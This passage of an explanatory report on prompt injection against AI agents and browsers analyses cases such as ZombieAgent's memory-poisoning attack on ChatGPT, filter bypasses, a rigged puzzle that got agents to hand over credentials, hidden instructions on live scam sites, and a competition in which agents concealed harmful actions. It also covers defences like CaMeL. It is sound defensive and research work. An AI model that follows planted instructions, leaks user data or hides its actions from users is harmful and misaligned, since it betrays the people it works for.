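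Bugcrowd, which received the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on September 30. OpenAI fixed it on December 16, 81 days after Babo's first report, and Radware published its account on January 8, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The fix was another rule about links, which restricted the agent from opening links that came from emails, with some exceptions, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*.

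In the same project, Babo got around a rule about ChatGPT's memory, which consists of notes it can save about a user and consult in later conversations. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using this memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail, but it could still consult its memory first and open Gmail afterwards. Babo put instructions in a file that, once a user shared it, made ChatGPT save a note telling it to read a certain email whenever the user sent a message. The email contained the instructions for stealing data, so sharing one file could cause leaks in every later conversation.

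As Radware describes them, these repairs were product rules, although OpenAI may have retrained the model too. The rules resemble the length check in Branwen's comparison with C programs. Each rule blocked one route, and Babo found another that the rule didn't cover. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* treats these attacks and repairs as part of a vicious cycle that will probably continue indefinitely. They are good evidence for that view when the repairs are narrow rules, but they don't show whether training the model on ShadowLeak would have stopped ZombieAgent.

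In September, after the first repair, the ZombieAgent attack still got ChatGPT to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Whatever training OpenAI had given the model by then had not reliably taught it to read emails without obeying instructions in them. OpenAI did not describe its method of retraining the Atlas agent on newly found attacks until December, so ZombieAgent isn't a test of that method.

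### Ways past two filters

ChatGPT checks image links with a filter called url_safe, because displaying an image sends a request to the site that hosts it, and an attacker can hide data in that request. The security company Tenable found that the filter accepted bing.com links without checking where they led. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward visitors to other sites, so an attacker whose page appeared in Bing could get a link to it that the filter would accept.

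Tenable first contacted OpenAI on December 10, 2024. While it waited to publish, it learned that another researcher had already described a similar way past the filter. They had apparently found the same kind of gap independently, which suggests it wasn't very hard to find. The advisory listed no fix when Tenable published it.

Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, uses a detector called BrowseSafe to spot prompt injections in web pages. Lasso Security, whose researchers had earlier broken into Comet and reported several flaws, got past BrowseSafe by encoding the planted text. Lasso ran this test in its own setup, so an attack on Comet itself would also have had to fool the browser's model and avoid any other safeguards. As in Tenable's case, the repair recognised the attack by its form, so it missed a variant that had the same aim but a different form.

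### Six browsers and a rigged game

AI browsers are a more serious target because the agent can act on any site where the user is logged in. The security company LayerX tested five of them, plus Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, with a web page containing a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers to simple sums. The final step was to open another page and copy some text. That page redirected to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the text was a set of login details. All six agents copied the details and handed them over. LayerX had put harmless login details there for the test.

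*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the results on June 24, months after LayerX had notified the companies. The article lists the outcomes.

| Product | Date of LayerX's report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | October 30, 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet (Perplexity) | October 20, 2025 | Closed without action |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma browsers | October 30, 2025 | No response |
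| Claude extension (Anthropic) | January 26, 2026 | Patch failed |

Anthropic's failed patch is another case of an attack that still worked after a repair. But LayerX doesn't describe the patch, so it could have been training, a filter or a rule. LayerX also doesn't describe OpenAI's successful fix or say whether a modified puzzle would get past it.

LayerX says the attack worked because the game persuaded the agents that real-world rules no longer applied. That is plausible, but LayerX reported no test in which the agent received the same final instruction without the game. The redirect to GitHub might have been enough by itself. LayerX also did not report how many attempts it made, so a product that failed once in twenty tries would look the same as one that failed every time.

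The puzzle is a hard case for training because the user had asked the agent to play the game, which meant following instructions on the page. A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved content would have refused a legitimate request, so the agent had to notice which step went beyond what the user wanted.

### When one site can reach another

Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington asked what an attacker could access after fooling an agent. Since 1995, browsers have had a *same-origin policy*, which stops one website from reading another's content, even when one page is embedded in the other. The policy protects a person who opens a dubious website while logged in to a bank. An agent that reads everything on the screen, as a person would, can carry information from one site to another despite the policy.

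Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven AI browsers in late January and early February. They completed an attack on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, using a malicious page that embedded a page from another site. When the user asked for a summary, planted instructions told the agent to include the embedded page in the summary and type the result into a form that automatically submitted it to the attacker.

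Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also let their agents read embedded pages from other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not complete the attack on these three, but they weren't trying to write sophisticated injections. The designs of four of the seven browsers therefore exposed them to the attack, but the researchers demonstrated a theft on only one. Real attackers would also face obstacles, because many sensitive sites don't allow other pages to embed them and some browser settings prevent an embedded page from recognising a logged-in user. An attacker could avoid the first problem by instead embedding a malicious advertisement in a page that the user trusts.

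Brave, Edge and Firefox appeared to keep embedded pages away from the agent. Firefox was the clearest case, because it gave the model only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. Even a fooled model can't leak an embedded page it never received. In the other four browsers, a barrier that browser code used to enforce now depended only on the model's resistance to prompt injection, so any failure of training there does more damage.

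The researchers also found that some agents mixed information from different sites when they condensed their memory. This could weaken a trained instruction hierarchy, because an instruction that the agent would reject on a web page might later look like the user's own note.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the companies more than 60 days' notice and received thoughtful replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI declined the report, saying it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. Microsoft partly funded the research, and its Edge browser was one of the three that kept embedded pages from the agent. But Edge was also the only browser tested whose agent read several tabs from different sites without asking the user's permission.

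More attacks on agents followed in July. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within about ten days. The targets ranged from Claude for Chrome to an agent's memory, and Constantin argues that the attacks share one flaw. But Manifold Security's attack on Claude for Chrome didn't depend on fooling the model with a web page. The extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, and it didn't check that a person had made the click. Another extension in the same browser could fake a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had chosen to let Claude act without asking, Claude read them silently.

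The remedy for that is a check in ordinary code, which no amount of training on malicious web pages would provide. A list of successful attacks on AI products therefore overstates the failures of training unless it excludes cases where the model followed instructions from its own software.

### Planted instructions on live websites

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as tests. Criminals have also begun planting instructions for AI agents, though there's little evidence of how much they have gained. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler describes two campaigns it found on live websites.

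In one attack, a website's owners disguised it as the documentation for a piece of programming software and filled it with keywords so that it would rank well in searches. They added text, invisible to human visitors, telling AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler traced ten such sites to one GitHub account. The site that Zscaler examined most closely also displayed the payment options to human visitors, so its owners weren't relying on agents alone.

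The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the copy instructed AI models to treat it as the official site and rank it first in their answers. Neither campaign took much skill. The DeBank copy relied on a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, which developers have had years to train against. The payment site's creators were a little more careful. They repeated their demand in structured data that search engines use, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text.

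Zscaler tested both sites on 26 models, using an agent it had built. Four models made the payment: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler had given the agent payment tools and no spending limit, so this was close to a worst case for a user. GPT-5.4 accepted the DeBank copy as legitimate when it saw the copy alongside other pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw the copy alone. No model accepted the copy when it also had the real site for comparison, which fits the finding that planted falsehoods work best where nothing contradicts them.

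Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", but it measured them in a sandbox with no real money. The cryptocurrency account named on the payment site had received some payments, all larger than the site requested. These may have come from earlier scams, so they don't confirm that any agent paid. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

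Such attacks appear to be becoming more common. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports planted instructions on live websites. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. Ready-made tools would let people with little skill use tricks that others had refined. But these tools may not work on current models, and the companies reporting these threats generally sell protection against them.

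Zscaler found two campaigns but doesn't say how many pages it searched, how many agents visited the sites, or how many ignored the instructions, so nobody can calculate how often real criminals' attacks succeed. The lack of confirmed losses is also weak reassurance, because a victim can receive a normal answer even when an injection succeeds.

### A competition that counted failed attempts

Public competitions fill part of this gap, because the organisers record every attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%.

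Each of the 41 scenarios had a user with an ordinary request and one place, such as an email or a code file, where the attacker could plant text. For instance, an attacker might have to make an agent mark an urgent contract email as read so that the user missed the deadline. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also didn't mention the action in its answer. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but could watch its responses and revise their text before submitting it.

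| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

These are the lowest and highest rates among the 13 models, along with three in between. They understate how often the agents obeyed, because an attack counted only if the agent also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 took it in about 2% of attempts and concealed it in a quarter of those.

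Unlike a real criminal, the attackers could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. However, the attackers had only one turn in which to succeed. Most of the models ran without reasoning, which may have made them easier to fool. When the organisers tried Kimi K2 both ways, it resisted slightly better with reasoning.

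Only 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. If the attempts on Opus had been spread evenly and been equally likely to succeed, they should have broken about 30 scenarios. The shortfall suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others, as was the case when paid workers attacked GPT-5-Mini-R. Successes on each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

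The differences between models are the evidence most relevant to training. A model's score on a hard science test was only weakly related to its resistance to attack, and the relationship could easily be chance. The developer mattered more, with Claude and GPT models doing noticeably better than the rest. Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to how the companies train their models, which is a reasonable guess, although the companies' models differ in many other ways. Meta-SecAlign-70B did worse than the Claude and GPT models even though it was trained against injections.

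### Attacks that worked on more than one model

The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks carried over mostly from strong models to weak ones. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never succeeded against Opus 4.5 and succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time.

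Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that gets past strong safety training exploits something more basic in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the attacks on Opus came from the minority of scenarios in which any attack on it had succeeded, and those scenarios may have been easier to attack on any model. The attacks were also few and had passed a very demanding selection.

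Some attacks could be reused widely, though. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. Between them, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. One such discovery can affect several companies' products at once, but it also gives developers an especially useful attack to train against. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier competition, also found that attacks often carried over between models, and that those discovered on the more resistant models carried over best.

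Reused attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model. Some attacks were included in the collection because they had beaten the older one, while nobody had attacked Gemini 3 Pro in the competition. The organisers also give developers the attacks on their own models, so a developer may have trained its next model on part of the collection. The organisers intend to hold new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models, partly because fixed collections go out of date so quickly.

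## Isolated oversight or structural flaw: the arguments

Attackers have found ways past many repairs, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Some see each retrieval failure as an oversight that the developer can fix by adding the missing situation to training. Others think the failures follow from how chatbots work, so training can only make them rarer.

### What each view predicts

If failures are oversights, training on a missed scenario should permanently fix the failure there and in similar scenarios. The attack should still fail when reworded or tried on the next model. Over the years, new failures should become harder to find.

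If the flaw is structural, attackers should keep finding new variants that work against every retrained model as long as instructions and data share one channel, and separating the two should stop attacks that training alone did not.

Stated this loosely, both views are hard to refute. Someone who believes in oversights can answer any new attack by adding it to the training set, while someone who believes in a structural flaw can insist that a working attack exists however many attempts have failed. A fair test would give the attacker a fixed number of tries per task, such as 300, and run for many rounds, with the developer training the model on everything found so far. If the attacker's success rate kept falling towards zero, that would favour the oversight view; if it levelled off, that would favour the structural view. Developers change their tests too often for their published figures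 to be compared across rounds in this way.

Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 partly support the oversight view. After training that left out the calendar function, one attack method stopped working on that function, but another still almost always succeeded.

### How programmers closed SQL injection

People who hold the structural view often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a flaw that plagued websites for years. David C discusses the comparison at length, mainly to warn that it can make prompt injection look easier to fix than it is.

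A website that lets visitors search for customers by surname might build its database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. Nothing in the resulting command marks which parts the programmer wrote, so a visitor who types a quotation mark can end the surname early, and the database will run the rest of the text as part of the command. This can let the visitor copy or change the whole database.

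Programmers fix this with *parameterised queries*. The website sends the database a command with a blank where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database uses the surname only to fill the blank, so if the surname contains a command, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody. This works even for inputs nobody has thought of yet, so programmers don't need a collection of attacks.

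SQL injection was slow to disappear. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. It took a decade of break-ins to get safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. Developers can mark retrieved text as data, train the model to give it lower priority, or scan it for attacks, but none of these measures enforces a separation. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, also called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of generative AI's architecture, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved,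 OWASP Researcher Warns*.

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone can fully repair a language model. He therefore advises limiting what the model can do, and not using one at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

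This argument explains why failures are possible, but it doesn't show how common they must be. While a database carries out every valid command it receives, a model has only a learned tendency to follow an instruction, and training can weaken that tendency considerably.

A chatbot is worse off than a database in another respect, because users sometimes want it to follow instructions it finds, whereas a surname never needs to act as a command. *AutoDojo* sorted its tasks by how much the user left to the retrieved content. Static attacks on an undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded 43% of the time when the request gave every detail (such as a new address to put on an account), 64% when it named an action but left the details to a document (such as paying a bill), and 88% when it left even the action open (such as doing everything on an online to-do list). The last figure comes from only 24 attacks,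 but a second benchmark with 114 attacks of that kind showed the same pattern (24%, 58% and 74%).

Separating instructions from data wouldn't solve this problem. Even if every sentence on the to-do list carried a reliable label marking it as web page text, the agent couldn't use the label to distinguish the items the user had written from those an attacker had added.

### Mathematical limits on training and filtering

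Several researchers have tried to prove that the flaw is structural. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider systems in which trusted instructions and untrusted text go through the same computation, no tamper-proof mechanism keeps them apart, and that computation also decides what the system does, such as whether it calls a tool. An ordinary chatbot with no outside safeguards fits this description. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee the same decision when someone rewords untrusted text without changing its meaning.

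Part of their argument concerns where text came from. Suppose a model has to judge from its internal representation of some text whether the source was trusted, and both answers are equally likely. The lowest error rate it can achieve is

½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text. It is 1 if the two never overlap and 0 if their distributions are identical. With a TV of 0.9, the model would misclassify at least 5% of cases.

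A training set is finite, but people can reword, translate or encode a sentence in a practically unlimited number of ways. A chatbot's good behaviour on its training set therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on other inputs.

That is true, but it applies to anything a model learns from examples. A model that has practised a million additions isn't guaranteed to get the next one right, but if it has learned the rule, it may never make a mistake. At one point Pant and colleagues show that a model's good behaviour isn't guaranteed and then conclude that it fails, which doesn't follow.

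The proof also assumes that the representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap. To support this, Pant and colleagues compared system prompts with user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B, but their measure can be small even for two groups that don't overlap at all. The property they study also isn't the same as security, since a chatbot that obeyed every planted instruction, however worded, would have it. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five attacks, although the attacks changed the wording of the models' answers. The proof is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises perfect protection through training, but it doesn't show how often a trained chatbot will fail.

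Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which separate software authorises each action, and models that attach a tamper-proof label to every token, as the experimental design ASIDE does. Being exempt doesn't make such models safe, because they still have to learn to act on the labels.

Other proofs concern filters. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. It assumes that the program leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. Suppose each prompt has a risk score and counts as safe below 0.5. Prompts that score 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on all pass through unchanged, so the prompt they approach, which scores exactly 0.5 and so isn't safe, must pass through unchanged too. The program therefore can't make every prompt safe.

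The proof is computer-checked, but its basic result covers only prompts exactly on the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions about how steeply the risk rises to show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through. A filter that rejects suspicious pages outright avoids the problem, because it treats two very similar pages differently if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues state that their results don't rule out protection through training or a change of architecture.

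*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) concludes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to build language models for which no efficient filter can tell hostile prompts from harmless ones. These models are deliberately constructed, and nobody has shown that ordinary chatbots resemble them.

An older theorem applies more directly to training. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. If the bad part has a weight of α in the mixture, some prompt of the following length will bring it out:

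(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β measures how different the two parts are, and ε is a margin of error. If training makes the bad part 100 times rarer, the prompt needs to be longer by only log 100 ÷ β, or about 4.6/β. Making bad behaviour rarer therefore gives less protection than one might expect against someone who can choose the prompt. But the theorem doesn't apply if training removes the bad part completely, and it covers prompts in general, without the limits faced by someone planting text on a web page.

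### The case for training, and the replies

A proof that perfect protection is impossible does little to establish how much protection training can provide. The best evidence that it can provide a lot is that, in the experiments with IH-Challenge, RETA and SecPO, it also helped against attacks it didn't include. If every new wording needed its own patch, training would not have improved those models' results on held-out attacks.

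The usual reply is that the attacker can adapt again. If a developer trained a detector on AutoDojo's attacks, AutoDojo could run the same search against the new detector and keep the attacks that got through. This is a serious problem for filters that look for suspicious text, but it is less decisive against training the model itself, because an attacker who adapts can still fail. Adaptive attacks on models trained with SecPO succeeded only about a tenth of the time.

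Stronger models may also be better at recognising whose instructions to follow. AutoDojo attacked five models without any added defence, revising each attack only six times. The attacks succeeded 52% of the time against GPT-4o mini, the oldest model, 35% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 17% against DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 9% against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against Claude Haiku 4.5. However, these models differ in safety training as well as ability, and Anthropic found in its own tests that Sonnet 5 usually resisted attacks better than the more capable Opus 5. Attackers benefit from stronger models too, as Google DeepMind found with its swarms of agents.

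Another argument is that people also fall for fake invoices and impostors, and companies employ them anyway. But a trick that works on one employee may fail on the next, whereas copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, and an attacker can practise on one in private before targeting the others. Companies also limit how much damage a deceived employee can do, for example by requiring a second signature on large payments. The comparison with people therefore supports both accepting chatbots that sometimes fail and restricting them in the same way.

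Finally, most security measures only make attacks harder. Pant and colleagues point out that this is how programmers contained the memory bugs that Branwen compared with prompt injection. From the late 1990s, they added measures such as checks for overwritten memory, randomised memory addresses, and a hardware feature that stops the computer from running data as code. Attackers found ways around each measure, but together the measures made attacks much harder. Programmers are still replacing older code with code in newer languages that prevent the bugs altogether.

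How much a higher cost helps depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an attack costs $500 to develop, chatbots visit the planted page 10,000 times, and each success earns $5. If 4% of visits succeed, the attacker earns $2,000. If training cuts that to 0.4%, the attacker earns $200 and loses money overall, which would put them off. But the training would barely discourage someone who wants a company secret worth $1 million, because even a 0.4% chance of getting it is worth $4,000.

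Attack costs would also have to rise a long way, since Google DeepMind's injections against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10 each. Still, making attackers try more often may make them easier to detect. David C notes that they will probably need to refine their attacks, so a company that watches for failed tool calls may notice them early.

### OpenAI's middle position

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) combines parts of both views. It says that early attackers gave chatbots direct orders, for example in an edited Wikipedia article, and that models without relevant training often obeyed. As models improved, attackers turned to *social engineering*, or deceiving someone with a plausible story.

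OpenAI's example is an email that closely resembles Radware's ShadowLeak attack and asks the chatbot to submit an employee's details to a "compliance validation system". OpenAI says the email worked 50% of the time in testing, a lower rate than Radware reported. Filters usually miss such emails because they would have to recognise a lie, often without knowing the background.

OpenAI therefore compares a chatbot to a customer support agent who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the agent, and some lies will work. The company gives the agent rules, but it also uses software to cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. For a chatbot, OpenAI looks for combinations of a *source* through which an attacker can influence the model, such as a stranger's email, and a *sink*, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as opening a link.

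One resulting safeguard is Safe Url, which is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the model to find another way. Safe Url is meant to catch attacks that get past the model's safety training.

OpenAI doesn't report how many leaks Safe Url catches or misses. Rules about outgoing data can have gaps, as ZombieAgent showed, and a confirmation request helps only if the user reads it. Still, a developer can write a rule about sending data without predicting what pretext an attacker will use.

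OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model will eventually resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using such a model won't always be practical or affordable. It therefore designs products as if the weakness will remain, even though it thinks the weakness may shrink.

David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more authority than that person. A chatbot reading a stranger's email, for example, could not access the user's confidential files. This is very safe, but an email assistant often needs to read a stranger's message and use the user's private calendar in the same task, which the rule would prevent.

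### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, deals with this by dividing the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it with an example in which a user wants to send Bob a message about a meeting and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel.

The *privileged* model sees the user's request but none of the retrieved content. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address, and sends him the message. Ordinary software then runs the program. To extract the address, the software gives the channel's messages to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return an email address. The software stores the address for sending the message, without showing it to the privileged model.

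A planted instruction to forward the user's files can't add a fourth step, because the program was complete before either model read the channel. CaMeL resembles a parameterised query, where the command is written first and outside content only fills a blank.

The value that fills the blank can still do harm. A planted message might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy, a short piece of code that allows or denies the call. A policy can forbid sending a message to an address that came from an untrusted source. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also gives an altered recipient address as an example of an attack that CaMeL can block.

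These checks happen one call at a time, so a plan that breaks a rule at its last step runs until that step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, a company may require its security team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. Their software checks the plan for that approval and, if it is missing, has the privileged model repair the plan.

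### What the separation costs

*AutoDojo* tested CaMeL with five models on 57 ordinary tasks and 389 attack cases. The attacks in the table are adaptive.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks successful, no defence | Attacks successful, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
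| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

As the structural view predicts, separating instructions from data with CaMeL almost eliminated successful attacks on every model. But the models also completed far fewer tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 23 fewer of the 57 tasks, while successful attacks on it fell by 204. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 17 fewer, while successful attacks on it fell from seven to two. CaMeL would probably have looked more worthwhile for Haiku against a more persistent attacker, because each attack went through only six revisions.

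Some of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to write a program for tool output it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed detailed descriptions of each tool's output to be reasonably useful. Developers have to write those descriptions only once, but a request such as doing everything on an online to-do list is harder to support, because the privileged model can't plan actions that appear only in the retrieved content.

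Estimates of the loss in task performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL as performing comparably to an undefended system, which AutoDojo's figures contradict for these five models. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), switching on CaMeL's policies halved the share of banking tasks that GPT-5.2 completed, to 37.5%. A rival design completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The test used only 16 tasks, so these estimates are rough, but a large loss in performance may be avoidable.

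ROPE, which some of AutoDojo's researchers developed, also restricts where the details of an action may come from. With GPT-4o mini, it completed 59.6% of tasks and let 4.4% of attacks through. But a defense that has little effect on completion rates for one set of tasks can lower them sharply for another. Progent, which had held up well in AutoDojo's main tests, cut GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 6.7% on more open-ended tasks.

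Using two models also takes more time and money. Tallam and Miller (2025) estimate in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that it roughly doubles the number of model calls.

The approach is harder still to apply when an agent operates a computer through the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model plan for every situation it might meet, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The average plan was 213 lines of code, compared with 52 in an ordinary tool-using benchmark. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

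### Attacks that follow the plan

Foerster and colleagues also found a way to attack such a system without changing its plan. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice that appears, an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. The quarantined model returns the advertisement's position, the agent clicks on it as planned, and the browser opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because they are hard to apply to clicks, which can log someone in or delete a file depending on where they land.

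Data can also leak through the pattern of permitted actions. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that requests a web page a secret number of times. The site's owner can learn the number by counting the requests, even though none of them contains it.

False answers are a more ordinary problem. If a user asks for a summary of a document that contains a lie, the quarantined model may repeat the lie, and CaMeL will deliver the summary as planned. Tallam and Miller note that a summary can also repeat a planted instruction, which the user may then follow. AutoDojo's few successful attacks on CaMeL were all in its travel tasks, many of which ask for a recommendation. This pattern would be consistent with the weakness but doesn't establish it as the cause.

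*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that help investigators examine digital evidence. Current defences try to find or isolate instructions, so they largely miss false claims. But such claims don't always work. The paper cites a test by Thornton in which planted comments saying that someone had already audited the code didn't significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it.

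### One inbox under both kinds of defence

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to read today's emails, reply to the meeting requests and summarise the rest. The table compares what two defences, a model trained against injections and a system like CaMeL, could do about four emails from an attacker.

| What the email contains | Trained model | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to forward confidential messages | Probably ignores it, but a persistent attacker may succeed | Blocks it, because the program has no step for forwarding messages |
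| A false new address for a colleague | May believe it, since there is no instruction to ignore | Can block a reply to that address, because it came from an untrusted email |
| An instruction to leave another email out of the summary | Probably ignores it | Doesn't help if the quarantined model summarises both emails together |
| A false statement that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday | May believe it | Passes it on |

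Developers can combine the two defences. CaMeL's quarantined model is still a language model, so training it to ignore planted instructions would help protect the summary. If the training failed, CaMeL would still prevent the model from forwarding anything.

The second email shows why good policies are hard to write. Colleagues sometimes change their addresses, and a rule that blocks every address found in an email would also stop the chatbot from replying to them. The system could ask the user to confirm each address, but someone who has to approve dozens a day may stop checking them.

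Neither defence deals with the false meeting date, because the email contains no instructions for the chatbot and the reply goes to the right person. The chatbot could compare the date with the organiser's calendar entry if it has access to one. That would expose a stranger posing as the organiser, but not someone who had broken into the organiser's account and also changed the entry.
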